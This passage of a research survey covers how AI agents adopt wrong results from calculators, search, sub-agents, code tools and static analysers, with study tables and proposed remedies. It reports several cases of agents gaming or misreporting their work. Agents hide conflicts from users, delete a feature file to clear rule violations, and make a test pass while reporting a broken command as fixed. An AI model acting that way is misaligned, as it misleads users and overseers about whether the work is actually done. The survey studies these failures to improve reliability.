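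Longer reasoning may help some models. On two kinds of science problem, Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its working was shortest and 21% when it was longest. Most of the other models, however, wrote very little working even when they had room for more. It may therefore be safer to have a separate program act on the result of a check, as Joren and colleagues do when they withhold risky answers, than to ask the model to check its evidence and trust it to act on the result.

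## Agents given wrong search results, reports and calculations

Tools can return false information, as well as accurate search results that don't settle a question. Researchers often study these errors with arithmetic because the right answers are certain and a language model can do many calculations without a tool.

### The broken calculator

In the same 2024 paper as their robot experiment, Sun and colleagues gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7) and corrupted each answer in one of three ways. If the right answer was 25, the calculator might return 21 (a wrong digit), 205 (a wrong size) or −25 (a wrong sign). In some prompts, they warned the model that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output.

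| Model | Best unaided score | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90% |

The warning helped four of the five models, and GPT-3.5 gained 30 points. But the table exaggerates the harm from the broken calculator, because the unaided scores come from each model's best prompt, which asked for step-by-step working, while the calculator scores come from a plainer one. When GPT-3.5 was given worked examples and asked for its reasoning, it got 87% right with the broken calculator and no warning. Much of its loss therefore seems to have come from copying the calculator's answer without doing the sum. Command-R got only 11% right even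 with the better prompt.

The models were better at judging the calculator's outputs than at ignoring the wrong ones. GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly when asked only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong. But in this test, warnings led the two smaller models to reject many correct outputs.

### Planted errors in three tools

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 14 newer models with a search engine, a sub-agent (a second language model that reads a document and reports back) and a program that runs code. They took a correct result from each tool and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

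The search experiment used 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. A plausible error was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. For comparison, other wrong answers were invented names or answers to unrelated questions.

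For sub-agents, the task was to summarise 45 documents, a mix of older papers, papers published after the models were trained, and nineteenth-century novels. The agent received a five-sentence summary of each document but not the text. In the main test, one headline claim in each summary was false. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer replaced attention, the paper's central idea, with convolution.

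For code, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed every number that the program printed:

*wrong result = s × correct result × r, or s × correct result ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100*

Here *p* sets the size of the error, from 1 to 100 for plausible errors, and *s* is either 1 or −1. If the correct result is 200 and *p* is 25, the program prints 250, 160, −250 or −160. Small values of *p* were more common than large ones, so a rough estimate would often not reveal the error.

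A simple program counted adoptions among the numerical answers, and a language model judged the rest. The language model agreed with human judges on 98.5% of the search answers and 94.4% of the summaries that the humans checked. The averages are for plausible errors, and the override rates cover only items that a model got right without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Lowest and highest override rates |
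|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 21.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash), 76.4% (GPT-5.4-nano) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.1% (Gemma-4-31B), 49.0% (Gemma-4-12B) |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% (Muse-Glimmer-30B), 60.2% (GPT-5.4-nano) |

No model resisted all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B had the lowest override rate for code but overrode 59.1% of its right answers with search.

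For search results, the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change, such as the first animal in orbit, and 56.1% for facts that change quickly. So the effect can't be mostly due to models reasonably assuming that the world has changed since their training.

Less plausible errors misled the agents less often, but still surprisingly often. The agents adopted an invented search answer in 36.9% of cases and an unrelated one, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6%. With code, they adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. The 35.5% average therefore understates the risk from an error that looks normal.

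Four larger commercial models did only slightly better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3% and override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The override rates are rough because each model had only one try without search. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, has an uncertainty range of 13.6% to 54.5%.

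Natural tool errors may do less damage than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to examine images, looked at 309 cases in which the agent had the right answer before a tool returned something wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). These agents could check the tool's output against the picture, whereas an agent that searches the web can check the results only against its memory.

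### Longer documents and combined tools

The highest rates in the study by Yang and colleagues came from questions about long documents. Seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions using a report of eight to ten sentences from a sub-agent that had read the document. With correct reports, the models got 99.2% right. When one decisive sentence in the report was changed, they chose the planted answer 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%.

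Some of the answers counted in that override rate were lucky guesses. The agents could not see the document and got only 40.3% right without the report. An agent guessing at random among four options would be right in at least two of three tries on about 16% of the questions. An agent that drops a guess in favor of a report on the actual text is behaving sensibly. The experiment shows how much one false sentence can change an agent's answers when the agent has no other evidence.

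Errors also accumulate when agents combine tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, look up a number for it in a table and do a calculation. Average accuracy was 98.8% when their sub-agent and code tool both worked, but 26.2% when both returned plausible errors. With search in place of the sub-agent, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 19.8%.

The effect was weaker on word problems. On 871 of them, the average override rate for code was 21.4%, but it varied widely between models. Gemma-4-12B overrode 1.1% of its right answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overrode 35.7%.

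### Right values that never reach the user

Agents that adopted a wrong result had often worked out the right one. Qwen3-30B-Think, whose written reasoning is fully visible, gave a plausible but wrong code result as its final answer 355 times. Its reasoning contained the correct value in 259 of those cases (73%), yet none of its final answers warned the user. A larger Qwen model mentioned the correct value in 111 of 173 such cases and warned the user in 12.

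The GPT and Gemini models mentioned the correct value less often, but their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have included it. Of the final answers that adopted planted search or code results, which are visible for every model, 4.2% included a warning. The figure drops to 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users in about half of its search cases.

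The agents may have adopted the tool's wrong numbers partly because they took their job to be reporting its output. When Yang and colleagues put the same numbers in a message from the user, six models adopted them 1.8% of the time on average, down from 40.2%. But the original instructions told the agent to "use the tool to solve the problem", so an agent that reported the tool's figure was partly following instructions. Moving wrong search or sub-agent results to the user's message caused no such drop. Wrong search results were about as persuasive there as from the tool, and slightly more persuasive under a heading that presented them as context.

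### What reduced adoption, and at what cost

An intervention is useful only if the agent still benefits from correct results, because it is easy to make an agent ignore its tools. Yang and colleagues tested three extra instructions on six models. "Compare" asked the agent to check a result against what it already knew. "Verify" asked it to run one different check if a result conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" asked it to tell the user about any conflict. The table shows accuracy when the results were correct and adoption when they were plausible but wrong.

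| Tool and measure | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

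"Verify" is the best choice overall, since it lowered adoption of wrong results from all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. But its effect varied between models. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong code results by 29 points and had no effect on its adoption of wrong search results.

In search, the "compare" instruction reduced accuracy with correct results almost entirely in one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models changed by less than a point. In the test with planted errors, Qwen3-30B saw the wrong answer on 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 without the instruction. It had probably stopped searching for many questions, which avoids wrong results but also misses correct ones.

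The researchers also labelled each search result with a source or a reliability rating and told the agents to consider the labels. Agents adopted 75.4% of the errors without labels, 74.9% with a "high" reliability label and 70.3% with a "low" one. Numerical ratings had a smaller effect, with agents adopting 71.5% of the errors rated 0.10 and 73.7% of those rated 0.95. Source labels made little difference, since agents adopted 72.4% of the errors labelled as coming from Wikipedia and 71.1% of those labelled as coming from X. Without the instruction to consider them, no label had a statistically significant effect. The researchers labelled only wrong results, so they did not measure how often a "low" label would lead agents to reject correct ones.

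Further training worked less reliably. The table shows the change in percentage points from each untrained model. For a useful method, the first figure would be near zero and the second clearly negative.

| Training method | Qwen3-30B: accuracy, adoption | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy, adoption | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy, adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers based on correct results | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
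| The same, plus examples of resisting wrong results | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preferring resistance to adoption in paired answers | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The training sets were small, with only 64 examples of resistance. All three models imitated examples written by Qwen, which may be why imitation damaged the other two more. A fifth method, which trained Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's word choices, did the most harm. The model's accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

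Finally, the researchers changed the models' internal activity. A simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish correct from wrong code results almost perfectly, even when the model had accepted both. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between correct and wrong results, then added some of it while the model wrote its answer. With a small amount added, Qwen3-30B adopted 45% of wrong results instead of 58%, and it still got every problem right when the results were correct. With four times as much, it adopted only 3%, but its accuracy with correct results fell to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, the small amount barely reduced adoption and lowered accuracy with wrong results from 17% to 7%.

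### When deferring to a tool is rational

An agent that accepts a wrong result from a good tool may still be following a sensible policy. Suppose an agent gets 93% of sums right, as GPT-5.4-mini did, its calculator is right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent. In a million sums, only the calculator will be right 69,930 times (0.07 × 0.999), and only the agent will be right 930 times (0.93 × 0.001). So when just one of them is right, it is the calculator in 98.7% of cases.

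This excuses much of the behavior that Yang and colleagues observed. They planted an error in every result in the test and did not tell the agents. An agent that always trusted its code tool would have had a 100% override rate in the experiment, but it would do very well in ordinary use.

But the argument holds only if the tool is much more reliable than the agent. If a search engine gives the right answer 95% of the time, it is right in only 59% of its disagreements with the same agent. The type of task matters too. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 53.3% of wrong results for simple addition, even though it could apparently do all of those sums without the tool. If an agent is right on 99.9% of additions and disagrees with an equally reliable calculator, each is equally likely to be right. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on models' beliefs. Tools corrected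 weak answers but also overwrote strong ones, and most of the harm occurred where the model had better support for its answer than the tool could be expected to provide.

The 98.7% is also an average over all disagreements, and some results are obviously suspect. For example, a calculator that returns a negative product for two positive numbers is broken, even if its earlier results were accurate.

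If rechecking is easy, the agent can do that instead of trusting either itself or the tool. In the example, it would recheck about 7% of its sums, or 76 for every wrong answer it could prevent. That is well worth it if a recheck takes one more line of code and the sum is a drug dose, but not if each recheck takes an hour of someone's time. In the code experiment, the fault affected every number the program printed, so an agent could have exposed it by having the program print the result of 2 + 2.

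The calculation also doesn't justify hiding a conflict from the user. An agent can give the calculator's figure and add that its own working led to a different one. If it did this for every disagreement, nearly all the warnings would be false alarms, so it should recheck first and mention only the conflicts that remain. Nearly every model called the code tool more often when its results were wrong, but the repeated calls returned the same wrong result, which the agents then usually reported without comment.

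### Agents that had a way to check

Some agents accept a false claim even when better evidence is available. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, built 55 office and software tasks to test this. In each task, the agent came across a false claim in a source such as a web page, a log or a tool's output, and had a way to find out the truth. For example, an agent deciding whether a database migration should go ahead might read that the compatibility checks had passed when they had not. The right decision was to keep the migration on hold until there was reliable evidence.

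The researchers tested six models inside five agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, which supply a model's tools and instructions. Across 14 combinations of model and program, the agents acted on the false claim and got the task wrong in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

*Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, the EnvTrustBench project's web page, lists results for each combination of model and surrounding program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest failure rate, at 55.3% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw had the highest, at 96.7%. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in 68.7% of runs in Codex but 90.2% in OpenClaw, so a developer can't predict an agent's behaviour from tests of the model alone.

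The 83.3% covers every run, so it is not an override rate. It may also be higher than a random sample of such tasks would give. The researchers developed each scenario over five rounds and used feedback from earlier cases to design later ones, which could have favoured cases that fooled the agents. Still, these agents could look things up, so their errors are less excusable than those of an agent that can't.

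### One bad result and a steady supply of them

In June 2026, *Don't Blindly Trust It* added a comparison with no results, to show whether agents given wrong results would be better off without any. Comparing wrong results with correct ones can't show this. Agents had the same instructions in every condition and could search as usual, but in one condition the search returned no evidence, and in another every search returned an unrelated paragraph. HotpotQA scores measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. Scores for FEVER, which tests whether agents can verify claims, and for the word problems are the percentage of right answers.

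| Task | Model | Correct results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Word problems with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Every agent did worse with wrong results than with none, but in the search tasks, some may not have believed the results. An agent guessing among FEVER's few possible answers would score far above 3.1%, so many runs probably ended without a usable answer. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching until it ran out of steps. Failing to reach an answer is different from adopting a false one, and a limit on fruitless searches might prevent some of these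 failures.

Wrong pages on a related topic also hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 9.5. But when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, it scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 when it had no results. In a separate test, corrupting only the first result did much more damage to Qwen2.5-7B, though not to GPT-4o, so recovery seems to depend on the model and the kind of error.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested single errors on a larger scale. The researchers took HotpotQA runs in which an agent had succeeded, replaced one important tool result with a corrupted one, and let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%.

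These recoveries are consistent with the high override rates that Yang and colleagues found. After a single bad result, an agent can find the correct answer in the next search and resolve the conflict. Yang and colleagues rewrote the results of every search to support the same wrong answer, so an agent that followed the "verify" instruction and searched again found the same claim. The instruction might work better when only one source is wrong.

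Suppose each search has a 10% chance of returning a false answer and an agent goes with the majority of three searches. If the errors are independent, at least two searches will be wrong 2.8% of the time, but if all three rely on the same faulty database, the error rate stays at 10%. A useful recheck therefore needs a different source or method.

An agent may also recover without noticing the error. In 54.8% of the judged runs in the workshop study, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant results, but they usually didn't notice fluent false ones. A user who gets a right answer and no warning has no reason to repair the tool, which may return the same false result in a run where nothing corrects it.

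Detecting bad search results isn't enough if the agent can't answer without search. *Don't Blindly Trust It* tested a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results if the two versions had too little text in common. The filter let no corrupted results through, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. When the filter discarded results, the agent had to answer from memory, which Llama could hardly do. When 70% of results were corrupted, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 50 points on questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by 5.4 on the rest, although that loss could be due to chance. The filter also assumed that corrupted results would differ between searches, so it would accept a false claim that came back the same both times.

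## Static-analysis notes in security audits of code

An agent that audits code can check a static analyser's notes more easily than a web agent can check its search results, because it can read the code the notes describe.

A simple linter compares code with a list of known patterns, such as a variable that the program never uses. More thorough analysers work out which conditions must hold at each line. This invented C function copies a name into a 32-byte space:

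```c
1  void save_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
2      char name[32];
3      if (len >= sizeof name) return;
4      memcpy(name, src, len);
5      name[len] = '\0';
6      store(name);
7  }
```

Line 3 stops the function if the name is too long, so an analyser can conclude that `len` is below 32 at line 4. Without line 3, a long name would overwrite memory beyond the 32 bytes, and an attacker might exploit that.

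Suppose the analyser makes a mistake. It might give a false assurance about the version without line 3: "The function checks `len` before the copy on line 4." Or it might give a false alarm about the version with line 3: "Nothing limits `len` before the copy on line 4." Anyone who reads the function can refute either note in seconds. Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models do so in *Trusting the Tool*.

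### Matching false notes with true ones

Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real security faults. Each pair contains a function before and after a fix, so a good auditor should flag the first version and clear the second. The main experiments used 187 pairs, and the other 729 were used mostly to develop and test remedies. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI produced 16,572 audits.

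The researchers wrote their own analyser so that they would know whether each note was true. Its notes list the conditions that always hold when the program reaches a sensitive operation, such as a copy. They also list any concerns about what the function doesn't guarantee at that point. The same function could come with different notes.

| Notes given to the model | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
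| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| True notes about operations near the fix | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | 83 vulnerable |
| False alarm that the added check is missing | 97 repaired |

A model might overlook the fault in the invented function after reading the false assurance. To find out why, Liu and Gao compared that audit with an audit of the same function that had a true note about the same operation. Both notes draw attention to the copy on line 4, so a difference in the verdicts should come from the notes' content. A comparison with an audit that had no notes couldn't separate the effect of the content from the effect of that attention.

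Some of the vulnerable functions a model misses with the false note may not be induced errors. The true note about a vulnerable function is often a correct warning, so the model may miss the function because it no longer has that warning, not because it believes the false assurance. This effect is probably modest, since true notes near the fix raised one model's detection of vulnerable functions by only 6 percentage points over no notes, a difference that could be chance.

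### What true and false notes did to the verdicts

Showing all the true notes changed accuracy by only 2 percentage points in both configurations Liu and Gao tested this way. The models may already have picked up most of the information in the notes from the code itself. In a preliminary experiment on Python programs, the reasoning of one of the models contained 337 claims about program structure, and none was wrong.

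False notes had larger effects, in opposite directions. The table shows the first four configurations, each compared on functions that had both true and false notes.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes | With false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | With false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
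| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar but was measured on only 29 functions, so it could be chance. False alarms made no model worse and significantly improved two.

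Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

In all these audits, the models judged single C or C++ functions in isolation. The functions in the main set had at most 150 lines, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. An agent that could open the rest of the program or run the code might catch more false notes. But the false assurances were deliberately easy to refute, often citing a line that plainly contained no check, so a real analyser's mistakes could be harder to spot.

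### Why accuracy can hide deference

A model defers to a note when its verdict moves towards what the note claims. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this because the effects of the two kinds of false note can cancel out. With true notes, deepseek-chat was right on 62 of the 83 vulnerable functions and 45 of the 67 repaired ones, or 107 of 150. With false notes, it was right on 53 vulnerable functions and 53 repaired ones, or 106 of 150. It missed nine more vulnerable functions but was right on eight more repaired ones, so the total fell by only one.

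Liu and Gao measured the movement separately for each kind of note:

*assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions judged safe with a false assurance − share judged safe with true notes*

*alarm shift = share of repaired functions judged vulnerable with a false alarm − share judged vulnerable with true notes*

*asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift*

A shift of 1 means the false notes moved every verdict towards their claim, and a negative shift means they moved verdicts away from it. If a model followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be 0.

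The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, then wrote down their prediction before running the seven new models. The new models had an average assurance shift of +0.11 and an average alarm shift of −0.06. Their mean asymmetry was 0.16 (uncertainty range 0.10 to 0.24), though the rounded shifts differ by 0.17. Six of the seven had a positive asymmetry.

The asymmetry can be positive even when assurances didn't mislead the model. For example, deepseek-flash with reasoning found slightly more vulnerable functions with false assurances than with true notes. Its asymmetry came from the false alarms, which helped it clear repaired functions. The two shifts are therefore more informative than the difference between them.

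A model's overall tendency to flag or clear code also limits how much notes can change its verdicts. If a model flags nearly everything, a false alarm can change few verdicts, and an assurance has to overcome a strong tendency to flag. For example, kimi-k2.6 flagged 79% of functions with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much. The new measure reduces this problem but can't remove it. Results also varied between samples for the same model: false assurances lowered qwen-plus's detection by 1 point in the main set but by 11 points in a later set of 300 pairs.

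### Why an alarm prompts a search and an assurance ends one

Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm gives the model something to look for. Given a note that nothing limits `len`, the model goes to the copy, looks for a check and finds line 3. A note that the check exists gives the model less reason to look, so it can move on to the next operation.

The models' written answers mostly fit this explanation. Answers from deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Answers from kimi-k3, one of the newer models, disputed 61% of false alarms and 24% of false assurances. In the first tests of qwen-plus, its answers disputed fewer false alarms (36%) than false assurances (45%), and false assurances hardly affected its accuracy.

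But false assurances may be harder to refute than false alarms. Refuting a false alarm only requires finding the line that contains the check, while refuting a false assurance requires reading every line that could contain it. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so it could usually detect both. However, it refuted every false note for 48 of the 57 repaired functions and only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the gap.

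The way the researchers built some of the false alarms may also have helped the models. When the fix had not removed a suitable concern, they claimed that a real check didn't protect the operation. Such a note could lead the model straight to the check.

Notes without a specific claim seem to affect models differently. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier analysis had found a piece of code safe or vulnerable. This verdict changed how readily the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe. A bare verdict gives a model no particular line to check, whereas Liu and Gao's false alarms often led models to the evidence against them.

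True notes can also lead a model to stop searching too early. In another preliminary experiment, deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and 11 with them. Given the same facts as a checklist to work through, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it declared more functions safe after completing the list. The sample is small, but these mistakes resemble the errors of omission that people make.

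### Checking the notes in a separate step

Liu and Gao first tried changing how the audit prompt presented the notes. The most promising change reworded each assurance from a condition that "holds here" to a claim "to verify". When the assurances were false, this raised detection from 64% to 82%, which appeared to be a large and reliable gain.

The result failed to replicate. The researchers had chosen the best of four changes using the same functions on which they measured its success, which favours lucky results. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code next to each note had no effect on false assurances, even when that line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

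The researchers had more success when they had the model check the analyser's claims and audit the code in separate calls. In the first call, the model received the function and the claims, and marked each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the code that decided it. In the second, it audited the function with the remaining notes and a list of the refuted claims.

| Method and model | Functions | Detection without it | Detection with it |
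|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded notes, deepseek-chat | Those used to choose it | 64% | 82% |
| Reworded notes, deepseek-chat | New | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check, deepseek-chat | Those used to choose it | 59% | 72% |
| Separate check, deepseek-chat | New | 54% | 66% |
| Separate check, qwen-plus | New | 78% | 84% |

In the final test on new functions, the separate check improved deepseek-chat's results by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when they were true. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large, and its detection with true notes fell by 5 points. Neither change for qwen-plus was statistically significant.

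The separate check may do more than cancel the false assurances. In the final test, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's score by only about 6 points compared with true notes, while the separate check raised it by about twice that. Telling a model that the code contradicts a claimed length check also warns it that the length check is missing. This might explain why just removing the refuted claims helped less in the earlier trials, by 6 points compared with 13 when the model was told they were refuted.

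The remedy doubles the number of calls, though the first one is short. Having the model audit the code before seeing the notes gained only 5 points when the notes contained false assurances. Prompts that told agents to verify search results or calculations had similarly limited effects.

Models' tendency to dispute alarms can lead them to reject true ones. When deepseek-chat only had to check notes, it rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns but 2% of its true assurances. This could be dangerous in a system that uses a model to decide which warnings to dismiss.

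*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested that arrangement on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When the models judged the warnings themselves, every model dismissed some of the real bugs. In the alternative design, a model wrote code that supplied the missing context for each warning, and a program analyser then checked whether the reported error could occur. Across four models, this design filtered out 78 to 102 of the false alarms and missed none of the bugs.

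### Linter feedback for coding agents

Agents that write code can benefit more from an analyser than auditors do, especially when it reveals something they would otherwise miss. An early example is *SWE-agent* (2024), a system for fixing faults in real software. It ran a linter whenever the agent edited a file. If the edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the system discarded the edit, showed the agent the error and prompted it to try again. Using GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 54 of 300 tasks with the linter and 45 without it.

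A difference of nine tasks could be chance, but the linter addressed a common problem, since 51.7% of runs in a larger test included at least one failed edit. The chance of eventually making a successful edit was 90.5% at the start of an attempt and 57.2% after one failure, so blocking a bad edit early could prevent further mistakes.

Newer agents have also gained from feedback. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. For example, one change added a command without its required test. Three Claude models tried to repair each pull request five times without help and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's company. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the new feature.

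| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with findings | Same, without deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 | 19 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 29 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 17 of 125 |

The findings helped most with rules that weren't visible in the code. When the fault was visible, the models repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs without help. This may be why CodeAssure's findings helped so much more than Liu and Gao's true notes, which described code the model could already read. But CodeAssure detected all 31 planted faults, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would respond to an incorrect finding.

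Agents often removed a fault by deleting the file that contained the new feature. The last column shows how often agents given the findings did this when CodeAssure didn't check for deleted files. A developer who counted only remaining violations would record those deletions as successes.

Correct warnings can also lead an agent to break working code. In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to clean up 13,061 programs that already passed their tests. Giving GPT-5.4-mini a list of linter alerts reduced the share of programs that still passed from 95.4% to 68.3%. In the programs that still worked, the model removed 90.4% of the alerts with the list and 45.4% without it. About two thirds of the alerts concerned style, so the model often broke a working program while trying to make it tidier. By the third round of feedback, it had removed more alerts, but slightly fewer programs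 passed.

False alarms did little damage in Liu and Gao's audits, but they can do more when an agent writes code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran an analyser after every line a model wrote. If it raised an alert, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. In one set of tasks, the programs had to accept connections from other machines, but the analyser flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions were to follow recommendations only when these didn't conflict with the task.

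Two differences from the audits may explain this result. The alert correctly described the setting, so the models couldn't refute it by reading the code and had to infer that the task required the setting. The system had also already deleted the flagged line, which pushed the models towards writing something else, whereas an auditor can investigate an alarm without changing the code.

Lunghi and colleagues did find a benefit on tasks that suited the analyser. With it, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share reached 63.5% when the model was asked to criticise and revise its own code without the analyser, but this used far more text. Neither Qwen model gained significantly.

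### When developers treat a clean report as proof

A developer may let an agent finish once the analyser gives no more warnings. This treats an empty list of warnings as assurance that the code is secure, when it only means that none of the analyser's rules matched.

On one set of tasks studied by Lunghi and colleagues, a clean report from the analysers provided no useful evidence of security. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote 102 working programs for these tasks without guidance. The published percentages imply that 89 of them failed a security test and that the analysers flagged only five of those 89. Of the 96 programs with a clean report, 84 (87.5%) were insecure, almost exactly the same share as among all 102.

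Using the same analysers to judge whether an agent has improved creates a similar problem. On another set of tasks, Lunghi and colleagues compared four ways of using analyser feedback across three models. All 12 combinations significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings, but only two significantly increased the share that a separate security judge considered working and secure. The benchmark's makers chose these tasks because analysers raised alerts on them, yet the analysers still missed 6% to 20% of the insecure programs.

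Requiring a clean result may even make code less secure. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise programs repeatedly and looked for lost protections that the analyser missed, such as a deleted input check. They found such losses in 12.5% of cases without any safeguard and 20.8% when the system rejected revisions with new analyser warnings. Deleting a check may not create any of the dangerous patterns the analyser looks for, which explains why the system accepted the deletions but not why they became more common. Perhaps the models sometimes avoided a warning by removing code, as Wynter's agents did.

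These experiments tested systems that use the absence of analyser warnings as a condition for accepting code or as a measure of success. They don't show how often an agent concludes from a clean linter report that its code is correct. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a closer example, though it involves a test rather than a linter. A Qwen model had to make a "flush" command send waiting output immediately. Instead, it made ordinary writes trigger the flush and left the command broken. The official test checked only whether a flush had happened, so it passed, and the model reported that it had fixed the fault.

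## Correct code output and instruction files that still do harm

A series of passed checks can also mislead a model in mathematics. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A program that checked those 40 values would correctly report that all the results are prime. But a model that concluded the formula always gives primes would be wrong, because n = 40 gives 41 × 41, which is not prime.

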